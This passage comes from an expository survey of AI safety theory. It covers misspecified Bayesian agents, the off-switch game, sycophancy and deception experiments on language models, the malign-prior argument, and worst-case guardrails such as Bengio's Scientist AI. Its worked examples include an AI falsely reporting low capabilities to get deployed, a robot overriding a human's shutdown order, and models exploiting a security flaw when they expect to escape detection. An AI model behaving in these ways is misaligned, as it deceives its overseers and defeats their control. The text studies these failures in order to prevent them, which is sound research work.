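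This model still assumes that both players know the rules of the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. That model makes a similar assumption about the players' shared prior, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely to hold in practice. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) provides a way to drop such assumptions. Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) are causal influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker. In the incomplete-information version, each agent has its own beliefs about which diagram is correct and about what the other agents believe.

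In their example, an AI system's capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI reports its capabilities, and a human who can see its true capabilities decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. The human is testing the AI's honesty, and she gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

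The AI thinks that the human is testing it for dangerous capabilities and can learn about them only from its report. It believes that she would gain 1 by deploying a weak system and lose 5 by deploying a strong one. It therefore always reports low capabilities and expects her always to deploy it. In fact she deploys it only when the report is true, so she rejects it whenever it is strong. The AI gets 0.8 on average, but would have got 1 by reporting honestly.

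Game theorists usually assume that players' beliefs come from updating a shared prior. That is impossible here, because the AI is certain they are playing a game that the human is certain they aren't. The usual solution, a Nash equilibrium, requires only that each player's policy be a best response to the other's, given that player's own beliefs. The human's policy must specify what she would do in the game the AI believes in. She is sure that game isn't real, so an equilibrium can have her act at random there, even though the AI believes she is rational.

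Foxabbott and colleagues instead start from the innermost belief and work outwards. Suppose the AI thinks that the human expects an honest report. In the game the AI imagines, her best response is to deploy it if it reports "low", so the AI's best response is always to report "low". The real human knows how the AI reasons, sees its true capabilities, and deploys it only if the report is true. This method gives the behaviour described above, but it requires a finite chain of beliefs about beliefs.

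A robot in the off-switch game could also misjudge how much the human knows. Suppose she knows whether the plan is good, but the robot thinks she is guessing. With the 0.6 plan, it values waiting at −1 and switches itself off, although waiting is actually worth 6. With the 0.95 plan, it values waiting at 4.25 and overrides her.

### Whether uncertainty is enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the objective gives an agent a reason to accept human oversight, and that designers should represent this uncertainty accurately. Some recent papers go further and treat this uncertainty as a requirement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from the principle that a robot should at first be unsure what people prefer, and warns against robots that are too certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling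 game* proves that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Carey's objection is compatible with that proof, because uncertainty may be necessary for deference in these games without being sufficient. Carey's faulty robot ignored the order even though it was uncertain about θ. Uncertainty is necessary only for a robot that decides for itself whether to obey. A verified module that overrides the robot's decision would work however certain the robot was, as long as the robot couldn't avoid or remove it.

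*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the opposing case that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal. The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled, and the paper accepts that uncertainty about the goal can make override helpful instead. It calls this the strongest available reply to its argument, but says the reply holds only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated, the agent regards human interventions as rational enough to be evidence about its goal, and it has no other source of the same information. The paper also discusses a different approach, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown. If that training worked, an agent might accept being switched off even when it was sure of its goal.

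## An agent whose hypotheses all miss the true environment

Carey's faulty robot ignored the order to shut down because the risky action was harmless under all of its hypotheses. Its model class was *misspecified*, meaning that it left out the true environment. More evidence can't fix this, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability among hypotheses the agent already has.

### Where the belief goes

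Suppose button A pays 55% of the time, but the agent still has only two hypotheses, that A pays 80% of the time and that it pays 20%. As before, the odds on the 80% hypothesis are four to the power of successes minus failures. After 100 presses, with a typical 55 successes and 45 failures, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the agent is almost certain that A pays 80% of the time, which is false.

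The weight goes to whichever hypothesis is closest to the data, and the measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For true probabilities P and a hypothesis ν, it is

D(P, ν) = Σ P(e) × ln(P(e) / ν(e))

with the sum running over the possible percepts e. In words, it is how far the log of the probability that ν gave to each percept falls short of the log of the true probability, on average. It is zero only if ν is exactly right. Here it is 0.159 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.297 for the 20% one. The odds on the closer hypothesis grow by a factor of about e^(0.297 − 0.159) with each press, which again gives a million to one after 100 presses. When A paid exactly half the time, the two hypotheses were equally far from the truth, so the odds wandered without settling.

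The closest hypothesis can still fit the data poorly. If A succeeded 80% of the time, the chance of 55 or fewer successes in 100 presses would be less than one in a million. The agent doesn't detect the poor fit because Bayes' rule compares its hypotheses only with each other.

Closeness also depends on what the agent does, since it sees only the results of its own actions. As Esponda and Pouzo (2014) explain in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, the right measure weights each action by how often the agent takes it:

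K(π, ν) = Σ π(a) × D(P given a, ν given a)

Here π(a) is the share of the time the policy chooses action a. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a hypothesis's errors about that action, however large, do not count against it.

### Actions that confirm themselves

A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a policy together with a belief. The policy must be optimal given the belief, and the belief must put all its weight on the hypotheses with the smallest K for the data the policy produces.

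Pressing A forever meets both conditions. The 80% hypothesis fits the results best, and under it A is better than B, which always yields 0.6. The agent therefore averages 0.55 a press instead of the 0.6 it could get from B, and further presses strengthen its belief. Pressing B forever is also an equilibrium. It produces no data about A, so the agent can keep its even odds, which value A at 0.5. That belief is untested, like the pump controller's pessimism about changing the setting, but here it happens to lead the agent to the better button.

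If the agent gives up on A as soon as failures outnumber successes, it has an 18% chance of never giving up. More exploration makes it more likely to end up on the worse button. An agent that uses posterior sampling, drawing a hypothesis from its current beliefs before each press, keeps returning to A until the evidence convinces it that A succeeds 80% of the time. It then settles on the worse button with probability one, although the same method is provably optimal in the long run when one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

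*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies posterior sampling with a finite set of wrong models and finds that the agent's beliefs may concentrate on one of them. When there are several self-confirming outcomes, chance may determine which one the agent reaches. The beliefs may also never settle, so that the agent keeps changing its policy even with unlimited data.

Esponda and Pouzo give an example of an agent that can't settle on one action. A seller can charge 2 or 10. Buyers take 34 units on average at the lower price and 2 at the higher, for revenues of 68 and 20. The seller assumes that sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4.

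If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This line predicts sales of 10 units at the higher price, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. If the seller always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts a revenue above 50 at the lower price, so the seller lowers the price again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36. The best fit then predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price, so the seller is indifferent between them.

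Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, if mixed strategies are allowed, and that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. If the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, and those that best fit the data all make the same predictions about every action, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which the agent acts optimally on correct beliefs.

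An agent whose hypotheses are all wrong can still act optimally. In another of their examples, a worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income but believes that each extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. If the worker estimates that rate from how tax changes with income, the estimate is correct at the worker's own income, and the worker chooses the best level of effort. A worker who assumes that tax is simply proportional to income mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate, which is higher, and so works too much.

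*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) defines a broader concept for agents that never settle. The procedure starts with all the actions and repeatedly deletes any that no best-fitting belief could justify, where the data may come from any mixture of the remaining actions. The actions left when no more can be deleted are called *rationalizable*, and they include every action that the agent keeps coming back to. Both of the seller's prices are rationalizable. If only one action is rationalizable, the agent converges to it.

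### A chatbot that confuses agreement with quality

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models, starting with *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Their agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, then receives a reward of 1 or 0. The true probability of a reward of 1 is p_S for agreeing and p_H for correcting.

The agent's model class has a single parameter, θ. It assumes that agreeing earns a reward with probability θ and that correcting earns one with probability 1 − θ. The agent can't represent a user who likes both responses or neither, so it treats every reward for agreeing as evidence that corrections are unwelcome. If it agrees a share s of the time, the best-fitting value is

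θ* = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

and the agent prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose agreeing earns a reward 60% of the time and correcting earns one 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, concludes that corrections would succeed only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns θ = 0.1 and goes on correcting. The dividing line is at s = 0.8, so an agent that has agreed more than 80% of the time stays sycophantic. These are the four main regions, with an example of each:

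| Chance of reward for agreeing | Chance of reward for correcting | Agent with one parameter | Agent that knows both chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Settles on either | Corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Keeps switching | Corrects |

Honesty is the only rationalizable action when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. Rewarding honesty more than agreement is therefore not enough to ensure that this agent is honest. Xu and colleagues apply the same model to hallucination, replacing agreement with confident falsehoods and corrections with hesitant truths.

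The last row of the table, which they describe as a cycle without an equilibrium, has no equilibrium in single actions but does have a mixed one, in which the agent agrees a quarter of the time. This makes θ* exactly 0.5. If the agent learns from its whole record, the share of times it agrees approaches a quarter, although its individual choices never settle. The record favours correcting whenever the agent has agreed more often than that, and agreeing whenever it has agreed less often.

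### Deception and the range of imaginable risk

For deception, Xu and colleagues use a different restriction. The agent can choose an honest action worth 10, or a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches the agent. Deception has the higher expected value if the chance of being caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

The agent considers only a limited range of values for this chance. If the true value lies outside that range, the agent's belief moves to the nearest end and stays there.

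Suppose the true chance of being caught is 0.9 and the agent considers only values from 0 to 0.1. However often it is caught, it still puts the chance at 0.1, so it expects 80 from deceiving but receives −80 on average. An agent whose range lies above 0.45 is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, honesty is an equilibrium, because an honest agent never learns how likely it is to be caught. Deception is not an equilibrium, because an agent that keeps deceiving learns that the risk is too high. Deception is still rationalizable, though, because an honest agent has seen nothing that rules out an optimistic belief.

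Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should shape what an agent can believe as well as what it is rewarded for. They call this *subjective model engineering*. They suggest, for example, a separate risk-assessing module that can't output a probability of failure below a set level.

The guarantee depends on the payoffs. In this game, an agent is honest if it always puts the chance of being caught between 0.9 and 1. If successful deception is worth more than 1,000, the threshold for honesty rises above 0.9 and deception can become rationalizable again. The agent is also honest only because it expects to be caught, so the method does not prevent deception that carries no penalty.

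### What the experiments can distinguish

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues ran both games on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each prompt included a record of the last ten actions and rewards, from which the model was supposed to update its beliefs without being retrained.

In the sycophancy game, the simulated user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat. The prompt told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the record to see what the environment really rewarded. The model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. Xu and colleagues tried a ten-by-ten grid of values for p_S and p_H, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. They measured how often the model agreed in the last fifth of each run and how often it switched.

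The results match the four regions. When only corrections brought high rewards, the median rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models. When only agreement did, the models agreed almost all the time. When both brought high rewards, the agreement rate varied widely from run to run. Switching was most common when both brought low rewards. Xu and colleagues write that their evidence "definitively rules out standard equilibrium models".

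That claim is too strong. The comparison is with an agent that already knows both chances of reward, while these models had to learn them from ten examples. A learner with a correct hypothesis class might treat the two chances as unrelated and at first think every value of each equally likely. It would always take the action that looks better and remember only the last ten steps. If an action were missing from those steps, it would expect that action to give a reward half the time.

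If both actions give a reward more than half the time, the one this learner has been taking usually looks better to it, so it tends to keep taking that one. If both give a reward less than half the time, it switches, forgets the first action's poor results, and switches back. If only one gives a reward more than half the time, it settles on that one. Apart from chance variation, this learner produces the same four regions with the same boundaries at 0.5. Its hypothesis class contains the true environment, but it forgets past results and explores too little.

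To test directly for the false link between the two actions, experimenters could show a model only the results of agreeing, then ask it how often corrections would earn a reward. The theory predicts that this estimate will fall as the rewards for agreeing rise. A learner that estimates the two rewards separately would give the same answer each time. The published experiment doesn't include this test, so it shows that the models respond to recent scores, but not what they believe about users. Choosing AGREE also doesn't show that a model is sycophantic by nature, since the prompt asked for a high score.

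The deception experiment is even less informative about learned beliefs, because the prompts supplied the beliefs. The model could REPORT a security flaw for 10 points or EXPLOIT it for either 100 or −100. One prompt told the model that it believed the risk of being caught was below 10% and that it rarely changed its mind, "even after failures". Another told it that it believed the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority. A third told it to estimate the risk from the record and keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

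Xu and colleagues varied the true risk across eleven values from 0 to 1, with ten runs of 50 steps for each prompt and model. The overconfident models chose EXPLOIT nearly every time, even when they were always caught, while the pessimistic models almost never chose it, even when there was no risk. With the third prompt, exploitation became less common as the risk rose, but often continued when the risk was above 0.45.

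The first two results show that the models followed their instructions despite contrary evidence. This matters to people who write prompts, but it isn't evidence that training gives models fixed beliefs of this kind. The pessimistic prompt also mixes belief with motive, since a model told to put safety first has a reason to avoid EXPLOIT whatever the odds. Under the third prompt, a model that reports ten times in a row has no failures left in its record, which may be why some models tried EXPLOIT again.

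### Enlarging the class

The most direct remedy is to add the missing hypotheses. If the two-button agent considers every rate from 0 to 1, its belief about A converges to 55% as long as it keeps pressing A, and it will eventually switch to B. A chatbot with separate parameters for agreement and correction no longer needs p_S to be below 0.5, only for p_H to be higher than p_S and for it to have enough experience of both actions to learn this.

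Once the class contains the true environment, the best-fitting hypotheses correctly predict the results of the actions the agent takes. They may still be wrong about the actions it avoids, so a larger class doesn't remove the need to explore. A larger class also requires more data and computation, and it will still leave out some environments, since even AIXI's class leaves out every world that contains AIXI.

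*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can blame either herself or her circumstances for what happens, and the best-fitting versions of both explanations fit equally well. Her model allows only for penalties, but she actually receives a reward. This error can change which explanation she ends up believing, no matter how small it is.

Competition between agents may not eliminate wrong models either. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, show that agents with a wrong model can earn more than agents with a correct one when the two play against each other. For example, an agent that thinks the outcome depends only on its own choice doesn't react to its opponent. This lack of reaction can work as a commitment, and an opponent with a correct model does best to adapt to it.

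### Allowing for error when choosing

An agent can also plan for the possibility that its whole hypothesis class is wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis by Formenti (2026), separates three kinds of uncertainty. *Risk* is uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are known. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which model in a set is correct. *Misspecification* is the possibility that no model in the set is correct. A Bayesian mixture handles risk and ambiguity by averaging, but does not account for misspecification.

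Formenti uses a decision rule from recent work by Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues. For each model q that the agent can defend, the value of an action is

min over p of { expected utility under p + c(p, q) }

where p can be any probability distribution, including ones outside the class, and c is a penalty that grows with the distance of p from q. The agent thus considers unfavourable alternatives to each of its models, but takes distant ones less seriously. It then combines the values for the different models, for instance by taking the lowest.

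Suppose the two-button agent has become certain that A pays 80% of the time, and c is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. With λ = 0.5, the total is lowest under the alternative that A pays about 35% of the time. The expected reward there is 0.351 and the penalty is 0.237, so A is worth 0.588. Button B always pays exactly 0.6, so the agent presses B, which is the right choice when A's true rate is 55%. With λ = 1, A is worth 0.705 and the agent presses A. The designer has to choose λ without knowing how wrong the hypothesis class is. If A did pay 80% of the time, the agent with λ = 0.5 would lose 0.2 per press on average by choosing B.

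Formenti's thesis applies the rule to large populations of players who meet repeatedly and see only part of what their opponents do. In the equilibrium it defines, each player's action is optimal under this rule, given a set of models that the player's own observations can't refute. Players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, by contrast, never suspect that their class of models is wrong.

Formenti proves that such equilibria exist if the penalty is continuous, and that more informative observations can only reduce the set of actions that players may take in equilibrium. Making players more averse to uncertainty has no such consistent effect. These results describe steady states but not how players reach them. They don't guarantee that a cautious player will earn more than an ordinary Bayesian, or that it will avoid a bad action whose outcomes support the beliefs that led to it.

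### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In *infra-Bayesianism*, which the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators introduced in 2020, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, rather than a single distribution that gives an exact probability for every percept. The hypothesis is correct if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. An agent can therefore describe the parts of the world that it understands and leave the rest unspecified, even if the world is too complex for it to model in full.

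The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward over the set. Suppose that under one hypothesis, A gives a reward at a rate between 0.5 and 0.9, which may change from press to press, and under another the rate is between 0.1 and 0.5. The true rate of 0.55 fits the first hypothesis. An agent that has learned this values A at only 0.5, so it presses B. A Bayesian that spread its belief evenly over fixed rates from 0.5 to 0.9 would start by valuing A at 0.7. The agent's rule also differs from guarding against the worst of several exact environments, which assumes that one of them is true.

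Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves guarantees for agents that choose repeatedly among options like the two buttons. The benchmark is the best reward per round that an agent could secure if it knew which set was correct, whatever happened within that set. In one special case, the learning agent's total shortfall after N rounds is at most of order D² × √N, ignoring logarithms, where D is a measure of the problem's dimension, so the shortfall per round shrinks to zero as N grows. Kosoy adds that a bound with D in place of D² is known to be possible in that case.

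This guarantee requires only that some set contain the truth, which is weaker than requiring one exact hypothesis to be true. If the two sets ran only from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.1 to 0.3, a true rate of 0.55 would lie outside both and the guarantee would not hold. A single set from 0 to 1 would always contain the true rate, but the agent could then not count on any reward from A and would press B forever, even if A always gave a reward of 1. The designer still has to decide how wide to make the sets.

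Kosoy left several problems for later work. One was to extend the results from repeated choices to reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) addresses this problem. Another was to find out when an agent could run such a method efficiently, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses.

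## An agent that guards against its worst plausible hypothesis

Even if an agent's hypotheses include the true environment, a false one can match it on all the evidence so far and differ only when the agent tries something new. Suppose the controller of a city's water pumps is considering running them for a day at a higher pressure than it has ever used. It has three models of the pipes, and all three have predicted every past reading equally well:

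| Model | Weight | Chance of a burst in a day at the new pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound iron pipes | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| Sound steel pipes | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| A corroded joint | 0.1 | 50% |

The average chance of a burst is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1%. If the city allows any plan with a risk below 6%, a controller that uses this average goes ahead. But the risk is either 0.1% or 50%, depending on the model, and running the pumps at the usual pressure will never show which figure is right. A controller that uses the worst model it still finds plausible puts the risk at 50% and leaves the pressure unchanged.

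If the weights are sound, 5.1% is the right figure, and a controller that rejects the plan is more cautious than the city asked. The worst-case rule makes sense if a burst would be too serious to trade against ordinary gains, or if the controller has reason to distrust its weights.

### Harmful hypotheses in the simplicity prior

One such reason concerns the simplicity prior. As *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts, Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior may be "malign", meaning that much of its weight may go to hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead whoever relies on them.

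The argument is about the *Solomonoff prior*, which is used to predict a sequence of bits and, like AIXI's prior, favors short programs. It ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years can outweigh a longer one that prints the same bits immediately.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses the example of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, or the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are themselves simulating ours. The argument then needs three premises:

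- Very short programs can simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings with aims of their own evolve in some of them.
- These beings work out that people in other universes use the simplicity prior to make decisions, and which parts of their own universe a short program would print.
- They arrange for those parts to contain accurate predictions, so that their program keeps its weight, until a decision comes up that they want to influence. Then they supply a false one.

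*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use where the stakes could be high enough. People ask the predictor what someone would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, then act on the prediction.

Mark Xu estimates that such a universe might take only 16 bytes to specify. This allows about 6 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life (a simple grid world where complex patterns develop), 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule about which cell to read. The observations behind an important decision might contain a million bytes, so he regards 16 as very few. The beings can also concentrate on the decisions and versions of the prior that give them the most influence. He guesses this gives them an advantage of a factor of a billion to a trillion, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

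These guesses are too rough to settle the matter. An error of 10 bytes changes a program's weight by a factor of about 10²⁴, and Mark Xu's own range for the size of such a universe runs from 10 to 1,000 bytes. The important comparison is between the program's length and that of an honest program that fits the same data. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and pick out, among all the places in it, the sensor that the data come from. The simulators may have an advantage here, because they would simulate only places where someone makes decisions.

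Critics object that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Mark Xu replies that the deviation comes from the plans of the beings inside the program, so the program needs no extra bits to specify it. Another objection is that many civilisations with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that the simplest one might have most of the influence, since a program's weight falls quickly with its length.

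The beings also can't see what their program prints. They must guess which features of their universe it reads, and they get no feedback on their guesses. Simulating other universes would take resources they could use for something else.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, written by a former sceptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but notes that it relies on strong assumptions about the simulators' universe. That universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they will never visit. The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important decision passes without interference. If it gave interference an even chance each time, ten decisions without interference would divide its weight by about a thousand. The essay's guess is that the prior "probably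 isn't malign 'in practice'".

A designer could penalise programs that run for a long time, but some fast programs might also contain agents with their own aims. Choosing the version of the prior at random would make the prior harder for simulators to target. A reviewer commenting below Mark Xu's essay doubts that either change would be enough. The reviewer argues that the danger applies to any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations.

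A false hypothesis could fit the data until its errors matter, even if no simulated civilisations are involved. For any program that has predicted well so far, the simplicity prior also gives some weight to a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until some easily described event and different ones afterwards.

### Choosing by the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that gives such hypotheses a say in what it does. At each step it ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the likeliest ones until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest:

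max over π of { min over ν of V(π, ν) }

For the pump controller, suppose a day at the new pressure is worth 0.9 if the pipes hold and 0 if one bursts, and a day at the old pressure is worth 0.5. An ordinary Bayesian controller that plans one day at a time values the new pressure at about 0.85 and raises it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic controller keeps all three models, values the new pressure at 0.45 and stays with the old one. With β = 0.8, it keeps only the two sound-pipe models and raises the pressure too.

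A pessimistic agent would rarely learn that something new is safe, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can act on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws a model of the mentor and a model of the world at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

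Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the controller draws a sound-pipe model and a mentor who would raise the pressure, it asks with probability (0.9 − 0.5) / 2, or 20%. If the mentor does raise the pressure and the pipes hold, the weight of the corroded-joint model falls from 10% to about 5.3%. After a second good day it falls to 2.7%, and the combined weight of the other two models now exceeds 95%. The controller then drops the corroded-joint model and starts to raise the pressure itself.

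Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help ever more rarely. The proof assumes that the agent's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that true rewards never fall to zero. Worst-case planning doesn't limit the agent permanently, because the predictions of models that keep their weight must converge to the true model's predictions of what the agent will see. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run.

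### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Let μ be the true environment and E any event, such as pressure rising above a certain level. Cohen and Hutter define another environment that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gave most of its weight to a hypothesis of this kind, but Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires only enough weight for the hypothesis to be among the models the agent keeps.

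While E has not happened, no observation can tell the two environments apart, so the ratio of their weights, c, never changes. As long as the agent keeps the altered model, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

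1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. The model class only has to be rich enough to contain the altered environment.

The required caution can be extreme. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1% and the altered one starts with a thousandth of that, a 95% guarantee requires the agent to consider enough models to cover all but one two-millionth of the total weight. If watching the mentor first raises the true environment's weight to 50%, the agent can ignore models with up to one 40,000th of the total weight. The value of c also depends on the event. Under a simplicity prior, an event that takes twenty bits to describe might make c about a millionth, and the formula would then give no guarantee with the β from the first example.

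The theorem would also apply to the paper held up in front of the camera. If nobody has ever covered the camera, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do so, even if it suspects that its reward comes from the camera. Once the mentor has covered the camera, for example to clean it, the event has a precedent and the theorem no longer applies to it. The agent's reliance on precedent also makes it avoid causing beneficial events that have never happened before.

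### A limit on the chance of harm

The same idea can work as a check on another system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *guardrail* that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which member is right, the committee's highest estimate is a safe upper limit on the probability of harm. When some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail should use only those that are plausible enough.

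In the simplest setting, the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the theory with the largest product. For the pump controller, the products are 0.0007, 0.0002 and 0.05, so the guardrail selects the corroded-joint model and puts the risk at 50%. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. Any theory with a larger product must then predict more harm, so from that point on the estimate is never too low. The theorem gives no figure for how much data this takes. It also doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because the data are then no longer independent draws.

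For the general case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight. They keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. Sound steel pipes have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 and the corroded joint has a ratio of 0.1, so the choice of α determines whether the guardrail considers the danger:

| Rule | Estimated chance of a burst | Decision with a 6% limit |
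|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 5.1% | Allow |
| Worst model kept with α = 0.2 | 0.1% | Allow |
| Worst model kept with α = 0.05 | 50% | Block |
| Largest product of weight and harm | 50% | Block |

The true theory may fit badly for a while by chance, but it is unlikely to lose much weight. Whatever has happened so far, one divided by its weight is not expected to rise at the next step. The probability that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that product, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, and the guardrail's highest estimate is a valid limit for every action at every step.

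For example, if the true model of the pipes has a prior weight of at least 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.005. Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit that needs no ranking, but it divides the largest product by δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Here that gives 0.05 / 0.005 = 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm. Under one theory, harm may be the harmful event itself, while under another it is a record of the event. This is the box and camera problem again, and Bengio and colleagues don't expect the data to favour the right theory. But if α is small enough, the guardrail will, with high probability, keep both theories until the records first fail. If the right theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

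### What the guardrail did in a simulation

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. Ten hidden yes-or-no settings determine how much each arm pays on average, so there are 1,024 possible combinations. The agent favours arms it expects to pay well, which are also the most likely to make the machine explode. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail blocks every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each version of the guardrail.

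With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the worst-case rule balances safety and reward better than the average. With equal priors on 1,024 combinations, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and very small values made the guardrail block nearly everything.

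Even a guardrail given the true settings allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%. The limit on each action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people will accept.

### From the guardrail to Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the guardrail paper and proposes a *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, explicitly accounting for uncertainty about which are true. The Scientist AI could estimate the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to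 develop the idea.

A working version needs more than the theorem. Nobody can compute exact posteriors over detailed theories of the world, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate them. Each time the guardrail checks an action, it must also search for a plausible theory that predicts harm. It needs a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something it can assign a probability to. The theorem also assumes that the posteriors are exact, but when they are estimated, an agent that learns to get its plans approved may find and exploit the errors.

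### The price of caution

A worst-case rule ignores how likely a hypothesis is once it is plausible enough to keep. If the corroded-joint model had a weight of 0.1% instead of 10%, the average risk would be about 0.15%, but a guardrail with α = 0.0005 would still put the risk at 50% and block the plan. With a rich model class, some simple theory will fit all the data and predict disaster for almost any useful action, so a guardrail with a very small α may approve nothing. A mentor can help the agent act again, but only if the mentor knows which actions are safe.

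The rule does not protect against a danger that none of the models includes. If nobody had thought of corroded joints, the worst remaining model would put the risk at 0.1%. All of these guarantees require the prior to give the true environment some weight. Infra-Bayesianism relaxes this requirement by using sets of environments.

Under this rule, a manipulative hypothesis can make the guardrail block good actions, but it can't get a harmful one approved as long as the guardrail also keeps the true theory. The pessimistic agent is easier to steer because it chooses by comparing the worst-case values of its options. Suppose the true model values a good action at 0.5 and a poor but familiar one at 0.1, while a false model values them at 0 and 1. The worst-case value is then 0 for the good action and 0.1 for the poor one, so the agent takes the poor action unless it asks its mentor.

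### Imitating a person as a safeguard

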